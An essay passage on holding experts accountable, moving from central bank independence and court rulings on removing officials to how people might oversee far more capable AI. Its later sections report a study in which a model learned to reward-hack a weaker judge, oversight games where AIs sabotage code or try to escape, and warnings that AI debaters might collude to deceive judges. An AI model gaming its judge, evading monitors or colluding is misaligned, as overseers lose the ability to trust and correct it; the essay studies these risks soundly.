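But Rogoff's banker would also do less to limit a fall in output after a shock. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3% if the central bank did nothing. A banker who weighed inflation against output as the public does would accept an extra 1 point of inflation to limit the fall to 2%. Rogoff's banker would accept only about 0.3 points, so output would fall by 2.7% and more people would lose their jobs. Rogoff therefore wanted someone who disliked inflation more than the public did, but not someone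 who ignored unemployment.

Rogoff's result complicates the evidence on goodwill. The Cornell MBA students accepted more inequality than most Americans did, but a difference in values doesn't by itself make someone a bad agent. The difference helps in Rogoff's case because the public knows the banker's leaning and wants it to offset a weakness of its own government, whereas pensioners haven't asked anyone to offset their wish for a decent pension.

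The economist Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1995 that a government that can't resist creating inflation may also be unable to resist sacking the central banker who prevents it. Delegation therefore works only if the government can't easily remove the banker, but removal must still be possible for the banker to be accountable.

### Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines when a democracy may bind itself in this way. He thinks expertise is necessary but doesn't justify independence, because experts could publicly advise a politician who then decides. He instead justifies independence by the difficulty of keeping promises, and even then he attaches several conditions, which The American Interest lists in a review of his book. The insiders' pension scheme would not meet most of them.

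| Tucker's condition | Setting interest rates | The insiders' pension scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal that the legislature can monitor | Inflation of 2%, with new figures every month | Better-off pensioners, with results in thirty years |
| Lasting public agreement on the goal | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | Only in vague terms |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their promises | Yes | Probably, since pensioners vote |
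| Tools that people can expect to work | Usually | Parliament's economists can't tell |
| No big choices about who gains and who loses | Debatable | Such choices are the whole point |

Tucker also has rules for how to delegate. The legislature should set the objective after a public debate. A committee should make the decisions, with one vote for each member, so that disagreements become public. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. Politicians should settle in advance what happens if an emergency takes the agency to the limits of its powers. The public needs enough information for its representatives to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement.

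He thinks some existing agencies fall short of these standards. Bank supervisors, for instance, usually have vague objectives and insist that they can't publish what they know about a particular bank. Legislators can therefore judge their work only after a bank has failed, an arrangement he calls a "trust us" regime.

Tucker's larger fear is that central bankers have become "overmighty citizens". He wants them to earn esteem by getting results. If they also ran competition policy and consumer protection, he argues, they would be so powerful that just holding office would make them famous, and they would have less reason to do the job well. He says they "cannot play at being Plato's guardians", and he blames elected politicians for some of the temptation. After 2008, governments could choose not to act because they knew the central bank's mandate required it to.

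Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the case for central bank independence had weakened. He said the argument from inflation bias loses its force when the main problem is too little inflation, as it was then. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have found it hard to provide the cheap money the economy needed after 2008, because savers disliked it and savers vote. He also argues on constitutional grounds that inflation works like a tax, so a president or prime minister who controls the money supply can tax people without asking the legislature.

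### Independence and inflation

Summers had earlier supplied some of the best-known evidence for independence. In 1993 he and Alberto Alesina published a comparison of sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

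The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence caused low inflation. He thought some countries had powerful groups that opposed inflation, above all banks, and that those groups secured both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans also remembered 1923, when their money became worthless, and might have punished any government that allowed inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. In developing countries, Alex Cukierman and his co-authors found that legal independence didn't predict low inflation, although countries that often changed their central bank governor tended to have high inflation.

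Sudden changes provide better evidence. In May 1997 a new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Bond prices soon showed that investors expected less inflation over the following decades, though nothing about British voters or banks had changed that week. Turkey's central bank, by contrast, lost independence. President Erdoğan, who argues that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Inflation in the euro area, where energy prices were also rising, peaked at under 11%.

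Independence therefore probably does reduce inflation, though by less than the gap between Germany and Spain suggests.

### Hitting the target and missing the crisis

Inflation was low and steady in most rich countries before 2008, so central banks were doing well on the main measure used to judge them. Meanwhile, commercial and investment banks were buying large amounts of mortgage investments that would nearly destroy them.

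Some of the rules that allowed this came from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, where central bankers meet. As The American Interest recounts, the standards completed in 2004 let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and banks naturally tended to underestimate their risks. The experts who wrote the rules came largely from the institutions they were regulating, and before the crisis they presented the standards as the product of the best available expertise.

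In October 2008, a year before US unemployment reached 10%, Alan Greenspan told a congressional committee that he had found a flaw in his understanding of how the world works. He had expected banks to protect their own shareholders. His answer was remarkably frank, but he had retired in 2006 after more than eighteen years as Fed chair, so Congress could do nothing to him except damage his reputation.

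Legislators responded to the crisis by giving central banks more power and demanding more information from them. Britain's Parliament moved bank supervision back to the Bank of England in 2013. In America, the Fed had refused to name the firms it helped during the crisis, and Ron Paul, a Republican congressman, found 320 co-sponsors for a bill to audit it. In 2010 Congress ordered a one-off audit and forced the Fed to publish the names. Paul kept campaigning because he wanted to abolish the Fed, so its defenders could dismiss reasonable complaints as part of his campaign. The American Interest's reviewer fears that Tucker's ideal of watchful democracy often turns into "democracy as revenge".

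### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The central banks next failed at their main job, controlling inflation. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain that October. All three central banks had a target of 2%. The Fed described the inflation as "transitory" for much of 2021 and kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022.

Much of this wasn't their fault. Ben Bernanke, another former Fed chair, and Olivier Blanchard found that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early rise in US inflation. Central banks couldn't have increased the supply of gas by changing interest rates after Russia invaded Ukraine. But acting sooner would probably have lowered inflation somewhat, and most forecasters at the banks had expected the problem to go away by itself.

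The overseers noticed the inflation, since anyone who bought groceries could see prices rising. The governor of the Bank of England has to write a public letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, and Andrew Bailey had to write many of them. Several reviews followed.

| Country | Who reviewed the central bank | What followed |
|---|---|---|
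| Britain | Bernanke, at the Bank of England's request (2024) | He found large forecast errors, similar to those of other forecasters, and out-of-date software. The Bank began to rebuild its forecasting |
| Britain | A House of Lords committee (2023) | It criticised a lack of intellectual diversity and a remit that had grown too wide. The Bank kept its independence |
| Australia | Three outside experts chosen by the government (2023) | They made 51 recommendations. A new board with more economic expertise took over interest rates in 2025 |
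| United States | The Fed itself (2025) | It dropped a strategy from 2020 that had allowed periods of inflation above 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls |

Very few central bankers lost their jobs. The US Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as Fed chair by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, with inflation above 8%. Philip Lowe, the governor of Australia's central bank, was an exception. He had said that interest rates were unlikely to rise before 2024, then raised them in 2022, and the government declined to give him a second term in 2023.

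So there was plenty of explaining and questioning, the first two parts of Bovens's definition, but little punishment. That may have been fair. An overseer shouldn't sack central bankers for inflation caused by the war in Ukraine, and working out how much came from bad judgement instead took people who understood monetary policy as well as the central bankers did. Parliament could see for itself that prices had risen by 11%, but it needed someone like Bernanke to tell it whether the Bank could have done much better.

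### Who gained from asset purchases

After 2008, short-term interest rates were near zero, so central banks couldn't cut them much further. Instead, they created money and used it to buy government bonds and other assets, a policy called quantitative easing, or QE. The purchases push up bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates and encourages people to borrow and spend. They also push up the prices of shares and houses, which helps people who already own them.

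The Bank of England eventually held £895 billion of these assets. It told Parliament in 2012 that the richest 5% of households owned about 40% of the financial wealth held outside pensions. In 2018 three of its economists estimated that its interest rate cuts and asset purchases between 2008 and 2014 had together raised the wealth of the richest tenth of households by roughly £350,000 each, and that of the poorest tenth by about £3,000.

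However, the same researchers found that the gains were fairly similar as a proportion of what each group already had, so standard measures of inequality hardly moved. They also estimated that the policy kept people in work, which mattered most to younger households. Someone who would otherwise have lost a job might reasonably prefer the policy, even if it also raised the value of a rich neighbour's house.

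The purchases affect taxpayers too. The Bank passed the Treasury about £124 billion in profits from them while interest rates were low, and the Treasury has had to cover large losses since rates rose.

Ordinary changes in interest rates also move money between savers and borrowers, but QE comes much closer to breaking Tucker's rule against big choices about who gains. He wants a legislature to decide, before the next crisis, what its central bank may buy and who covers the losses. A mandate written narrowly can become very broad when circumstances change, even if the experts do exactly what the law requires.

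### Experts who mark their own work

Central banks also do much of the research on whether their policies work. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central banks' findings with those of academic economists, using 54 studies of the effect of quantitative easing (QE) on output or inflation in the United States, Britain and the euro area. All the central bank papers that tested for an effect on output found a statistically significant one, but only half of the academic papers did.

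On average, the studies found that purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised its output by 0.24% at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported effects about 0.15 percentage points larger than those written entirely by academics. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank economists who reported larger effects of QE on output had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as half the distance from economist to senior economist. Among 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that managers always review papers before release. Unlike central bank researchers overall, those at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked QE, found it less effective than academics did, although that result is statistically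 weak.

All of this could happen without anyone being dishonest. People who believe in economic policy may be more likely to work at a central bank, and may then trust evidence that the policy works. Academics have their own bias because journals prefer striking results, but that should lead them to find larger effects rather than smaller ones.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data and found the evidence for a gap in estimated effects much less convincing. They have a stake in the result, since both worked at the Bank of England, Martin Weale sat on its interest rate committee, and the comparison includes their own papers. But their statistical point is a good one, because the standard method minimises squared errors and so a few extreme studies can have a large influence.

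Suppose five central bank papers estimate effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.3, while five academic papers estimate 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The central bank average is 0.4, twice the academic average, but the middle estimate, or median, is 0.2 in both groups. When Weale and Wieladek used a method based on the median, the actual gap between central bank and academic estimates fell from 0.15 points to 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. Their other methods mostly gave similar results.

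The typical central bank paper may therefore be much like the typical academic one. But all the large outliers came from papers with a high share of central bank authors, and Fabo and colleagues note that the five papers with the largest output effects all appeared in journals. Those papers may be flukes or the clearest examples of the problem. Weale and Wieladek also confirm the results on tone and careers. The career result is more worrying for accountability, because an economist who sees which colleagues get promoted can work out which findings are rewarded without being told.

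Parliament can at least read the academic papers, and the European Central Bank published the critical study by Fabo and colleagues in its own working paper series. If everyone able to evaluate the pension scheme worked for the company, nobody could compare their findings with those of outsiders.

### Mudie's complaint

In June 2011 George Mudie, the senior Labour member of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, questioned Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England. Mudie complained that all MPs could do was "ask simple questions and listen to your very erudite explanations". He wanted to know what good that sort of accountability was to elected politicians.

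Tucker, who was also there, recalls that he and King replied that monthly decisions belonged to the Bank as long as Parliament kept it independent, but that Parliament could change or abolish the arrangement. MPs need to decide whether the country is better off with an independent Bank. For that they can look at inflation over several years, without having to win an argument with the governor about next month's interest rate.

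This is a reasonable answer, but the sanction it leaves Mudie with is drastic. Abolishing the Bank's independence over one bad decision would frighten investors and might well do more harm than the decision did. If the governor knows that MPs understand this, the threat may have little influence on the next meeting. Questioning still has some effect, because a governor who has to explain a decision in public will usually want a decent explanation. Tucker thinks it is healthy for people to keep arguing about whether central banks should be independent.

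The answer also assumes that MPs can trust the figures. In Britain, a separate statistics office measures inflation, and shoppers would notice if its figures were badly wrong. In Argentina, by contrast, the government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation was around 10% while private estimates were often more than twice that.

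King's answer works because the gap between MPs and central bankers is bounded, in Rost's sense. It would help pensioners much less, because their scheme takes thirty years to show results.

### Two rulings on removal

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases involving McCallum's difficulty, that officials must be hard but not impossible to remove.

Trump v. Slaughter concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these, telling her that keeping her would be "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the Court sided with him by six votes to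 three. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss people who exercise it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and left the heads of most independent agencies without protection from such dismissals.

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. The law gives governors fourteen-year terms and allows a president to remove them only "for cause". In Trump v. Cook, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while the case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that courts can review such a removal, and that a governor must first have notice of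 the charges and a chance to answer them.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The majority justified the exception for the Fed mainly by history, because the first Congress had set up a national bank whose directors the president didn't control. It didn't rely on a general principle that expert bodies need independence. A new American agency that supervised AI companies, or ran pensions with a company's AI, would have no such history behind it, so presidents could probably dismiss its heads whenever they liked.

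The Court left several questions open. It rejected Trump's definition of cause as too loose and Cook's as too strict, but didn't supply its own. It said only that the threshold should be substantial and that it depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. No court has yet established what Cook did. Jones Day points out in *SCOTUS: Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies Are Unconstitutional* (2026) that it is also unclear to what extent the Fed can continue regulating banks, which looks a lot like executive power, while its governors keep their protection. Congress could also rewrite the law to make governors easier or harder to remove.

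Trump soon tried again to remove Cook. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reports that the White House told her on 7 August that he was considering firing her. In September the Fed raised interest rates, although Trump wanted a cut. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her at the White House, in private but with a published transcript. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, notes that no earlier president had tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113 years.

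The hearing is now due on 14 December 2026. Both sides have asked the trial judge to pause the court case until after the hearing, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). But in mid-November Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said she wouldn't attend under the current rules. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that Lowell wants a different panel and time to examine the evidence. He objects in particular to Kevin Hassett, who has advised Trump on economic policy.

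### Accountability or capture

Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that Cook says the case is really about her refusal to give in to political pressure on interest rates. If so, Trump is trying to capture the central bank so that it serves him instead of its mandate. But if Trump's accusation is true, Cook lied on a financial document and is using her independence to avoid the consequences.

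Trump's supporters can make a democratic argument that doesn't depend on Cook's mortgages, which is that Americans elected him and not her. If a president can't dismiss the people who set interest rates, voters who are angry about their mortgage payments have nobody to punish. The majority in Slaughter accepted something like this argument for most agencies, and one advantage is that voters now know whom to blame for what the Federal Trade Commission does. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision gives presidents unbridled authority (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

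The argument is weaker for the Fed because elected politicians already control it in other ways. Congress set its goals and can change them by passing a law. Presidents choose its governors, with the Senate's approval. The seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so a seat opens every two years even if nobody resigns, and a president can fill at least two in a four-year term. Trump chose the current chair, Kevin Warsh, who led the Fed in raising rates against Trump's wishes. Voters can change monetary policy through these routes, but slowly and in public, which makes it harder for a president to create a boom just before an election.

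That suggests a rough way to tell accountability from capture. Oversight counts as accountability when officials are judged against a mandate that a legislature set in advance, and can answer the charges before someone who hasn't already decided. It counts as capture when the person applying the penalty wants a particular decision and would drop the matter if he got it. The majority in Cook drew a similar line, asking whether the stated cause really shows that someone is unfit for the job or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

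By that test, an Australian government that replaces a governor at the end of his term after a bad forecast is holding him to account. Erdoğan's removal of governors who wouldn't cut interest rates looks much more like capture. It would still have been capture if lower rates had turned out to be right, because the governors' job was to pursue the mandate rather than please Erdoğan.

Cook's case is harder because she might have broken the law, and Trump might still be interested only because of how she votes. It would help to know whether he would treat an ally the same way. Her lawyers cite press reports that a third of his cabinet made the same kind of error on their own mortgages. If that is right, it suggests he singled her out, but it doesn't settle whether she committed fraud. An independent judge could decide that without knowing anything about monetary policy.

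Protecting experts from politicians also doesn't protect them from other groups. The people who wrote the Basel rules were well insulated from voters, but banks still had too much influence over them. A pension agency that no president could control might still fall under the influence of the only company that understood its scheme.

Overseers who can't judge an expert's work may attack whatever they can understand. Most people can't tell whether the Fed was right to raise interest rates in September, but they know what it means to lie on a mortgage form. The less the public understood the three hundred insiders' work, the more any attempt to remove them would probably focus on their tax returns and private lives. Critics would sometimes catch a real crook that way, but they wouldn't learn whether the pension scheme was any good.

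## Can people check those who outthink them?

Investigating an expert's finances is a poor substitute for checking the expert's work. Overseers would do better with a way to judge work they couldn't have done themselves, but Rost argues that a large enough difference in ability would defeat most of the familiar methods. He says theories of government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has examined this assumption because it has always been true.

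### Rost's six tests

Rost's test case is a superintelligent AI with a limited public job, such as checking whether countries follow a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers and can suspend or dissolve the AI's role. He even assumes the AI sincerely tries to do its job. He judges the arrangement on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What Rost asks |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the AI meet a defensible standard for rightful authority? |
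| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can others penalise it? |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? |
| Subsidiarity | Does it hold only the powers that lower levels of government can't use well? |
| Resilience | If it fails, does everything else keep working? |

Rost concludes that the arrangement fails on at least four of these: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Better design might fix subsidiarity and resilience. For example, several AIs could check one another, so that a single failure wouldn't disable the whole system. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it means to contest a decision when the decision-maker can outthink everyone who objects.

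He also distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a decision. Opacity means they can't see the reasoning. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the workings secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so experts could have understood it if the company had published it. Incomprehensibility means people have all the reasoning and still can't follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion isn't incomprehensible in this sense, because a patient reader can follow it to the end.

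Parliament has all forty thousand pages of the pension scheme, so the scheme isn't opaque. It is harder to say whether it is incomprehensible or just very long. Parliament has a staffing problem if ten times as many economists could work the scheme out in five years, and the problem Rost describes if no number of economists ever could.

Rost's most original claim is that under a radical gap, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail together, because each needs overseers who can evaluate what the powerful are doing. At present, one of these safeguards can fail while the others hold. For example, a central bank may explain itself badly, but a committee can still question the governor and politicians can still appoint someone else.

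Safeguards protect less when they all rely on the same experts. Suppose three safeguards each miss a bad decision 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. If all three rely on the same economists, and those economists miss 20% of bad decisions, then all three miss that same 20%, which is 25 times as many.

### What Rost argues and what he assumes

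Rost makes a good case that the safeguards all depend on overseers' judgement, but part of his conclusion is true by definition. A radical gap is one where overseers can no longer judge the work, so safeguards that rely on their judgement must fail. This definition doesn't establish how large such a gap has to be, or whether three hundred people with a strong AI would create one.

He also assumes that the AI's advantage comes from kinds of thinking that people can't follow. But it can also come from speed, or from trying a billion possibilities, and then people may be able to check the result easily even though they couldn't have done the search themselves. He considers only one superintelligent AI, though he acknowledges that several with different aims might change the analysis.

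Some safeguards don't require much understanding. Rost recounts that in 458 BC Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and that he resigned after sixteen days. Dictators could serve for at most six months, so Romans needed only a calendar to see whether one had overstayed, though they would have needed soldiers to remove him. Rost accepts that sanctions are the most workable part of accountability, but warns that a much abler agent might find ways around them.

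In Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of a related fear, that AI agents will turn on the people they work for. He says it doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents, who profit when their employers can't see what they know and do. By that reasoning, a dim mechanic whom nobody watches can cheat as easily as a brilliant one. That is a fair point about ordinary agents, but the literature seldom covers agents far more intelligent than their employers.

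Rost also anticipates the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions have a mixed record on the same tests, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. So the tests aren't rigged, but someone who cares only about results could still reject them.

### Judging results against a target

Patients who can't perform heart surgery can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients survive. A legislature can likewise set experts a target, as it does with inflation, and check whether they meet it. It has to choose the target beforehand, or the experts can pick whichever number turned out well. It also needs its own measurements and some idea of what would have happened anyway, since pensions might rise because the stock market boomed and not because of anything the experts did.

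The main weakness is that a target is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose parliament requires the average pension to reach £1,000 a month. The insiders could pay 90% of pensioners £1,100 and the other 10% £100, and hit the target exactly. Parliament could add a minimum pension, but the insiders would probably be better at finding the next loophole than parliament would be at closing it. Rost adds that a much more capable agent might be the only one able to tell whether the target still measured what people cared about.

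Something similar happens when people train AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker model judged correct. The weaker model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The stronger model improved at first. Later, it got fewer answers right but its score from the judge kept rising, because it had learned which wrong answers the judge would accept.

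The researchers noticed only because they had the correct answers. Nobody has such answers for open-ended research or for decisions that trade one value against another, which is where a weak judge most needs help.

A target works best when the result comes soon and people can see it for themselves. But central banks were meeting their inflation targets shortly before the 2008 crisis, and a pension scheme could look healthy for decades while moving more and more risk onto pensioners.

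### Checking a proof nobody could have found

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. Mathematical proofs can be an extreme case. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked in full against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

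On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the AI made by his employer, Anthropic. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after four checks:

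1. The statement is right. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

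Two of those programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't have fooled them. One program accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Understanding the proof has taken longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) published scripts that let anyone repeat his checks, along with a guide for human readers. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved statements. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they could fully explain why. A much shorter version of the proof, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed the checks. The insiders might also be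 able to shorten their forty thousand pages if someone required them to try.

People still have to check that a formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a statement and reports an error only when someone tries to prove it.

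Mismatches like this occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Some statements also depend on thousands of lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has read carefully.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true for most of us, but with the Riemann proof we can rely on dozens of people who could each have found a fault, which is much safer than taking Anthropic's word for it.

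### Why the pension scheme has no such proof

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians mostly agree on theirs, whereas a pension scheme starts from guesses about how long people will live and what investments will earn. Suppose a fund has £100 billion, earns 3% a year and pays out £5 billion at the end of each year. After n years, the amount left in billions of pounds is:

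166.7 − 66.7 × 1.03ⁿ

A computer can check the formula and confirm that, at the assumed rate of return, the fund lasts thirty years with nearly £5 billion to spare. But if investments earn 2% instead, the money runs out in the 26th year, and no proof can establish what investments will earn.

Before anyone could prove that nearly every pensioner would be "better off", parliament would also have to define the term, including whether a bigger but riskier pension counts. The definition depends on what people value, and the insiders have no special authority over that.

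Proofs could still save parliament a lot of work. The insiders could prove that their software follows the published rules, or that the money will last if stated conditions hold. Parliament's economists could then spend their year arguing about a few pages of assumptions instead of tracing the consequences through forty thousand pages.

### Setting experts against each other

Where there is no proof, overseers can ask a second expert to attack the first one's work. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested this as a way to supervise AI systems that are cleverer than people. Two AIs argue, and a person decides which is right. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to follow all of it. If a rival AI says that page 31,000 counts the same tax twice, parliament's economists can check that page.

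Debate works if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Khan and co-authors (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judges. Kenton and co-authors found much less benefit when nothing was hidden (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024).

More recent experiments use human judges and compare debate to consulting a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer and takes questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

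For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from the AIs. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. In both experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

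| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped both times, while a single adviser didn't, but 57.6% accuracy isn't much better than chance. Judges did better when Carro and colleagues combined their separate votes and gave more weight to confident people. Accuracy then rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges didn't improve accuracy.

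Weaker AI judges were less dependable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. A parliament that left the judging to a weaker AI couldn't count on debate to help.

Good debaters can also win on style. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates they gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

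The researchers first tested the tricks on AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so a typical debater might gain less. But an enhanced minority could also test its arguments before using them on parliament.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps weaker AI judges assess stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely noting them. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit. Five pairings is a small sample, but it seems sensible for a parliament to read the pages a critic disputes rather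 than just record that the experts disagree.

A critic can also make a weak judge harder to game. When Kenton and colleagues added one to their mathematics training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the stronger model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

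### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chances depend on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to get past the other's oversight. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one they lose.

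They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger in general ability if the overseer could use a chain of trusted AIs, each supervising one a little stronger than itself.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
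| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the AI being supervised gets stronger. Debate did best because more capable judges made better judgments, while greater ability barely helped debaters fool them.

A chain of overseers makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours overseers enough to give them an even chance against an opponent 400 points stronger. With one trusted AI halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three AIs in between, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. So moderately enhanced people might help check highly enhanced ones, but too many layers would make oversight less reliable.

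Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that the gaps in ability used in experiments may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI. Researchers create these gaps by hiding information from the judge or making the judge a weaker model, and a real gap would probably differ in other ways too. Judges may also need a minimum level of ability before debate helps them. The experiments therefore give some reason for optimism about limited gaps, but very little evidence about radical ones.

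### When the rivals want the same thing

A debate is useful only if each side gains by exposing the other. Researchers can arrange this for AI debaters by giving one side whatever reward the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that without opposed rewards, debaters have reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced AIs might work together to deceive the judge.

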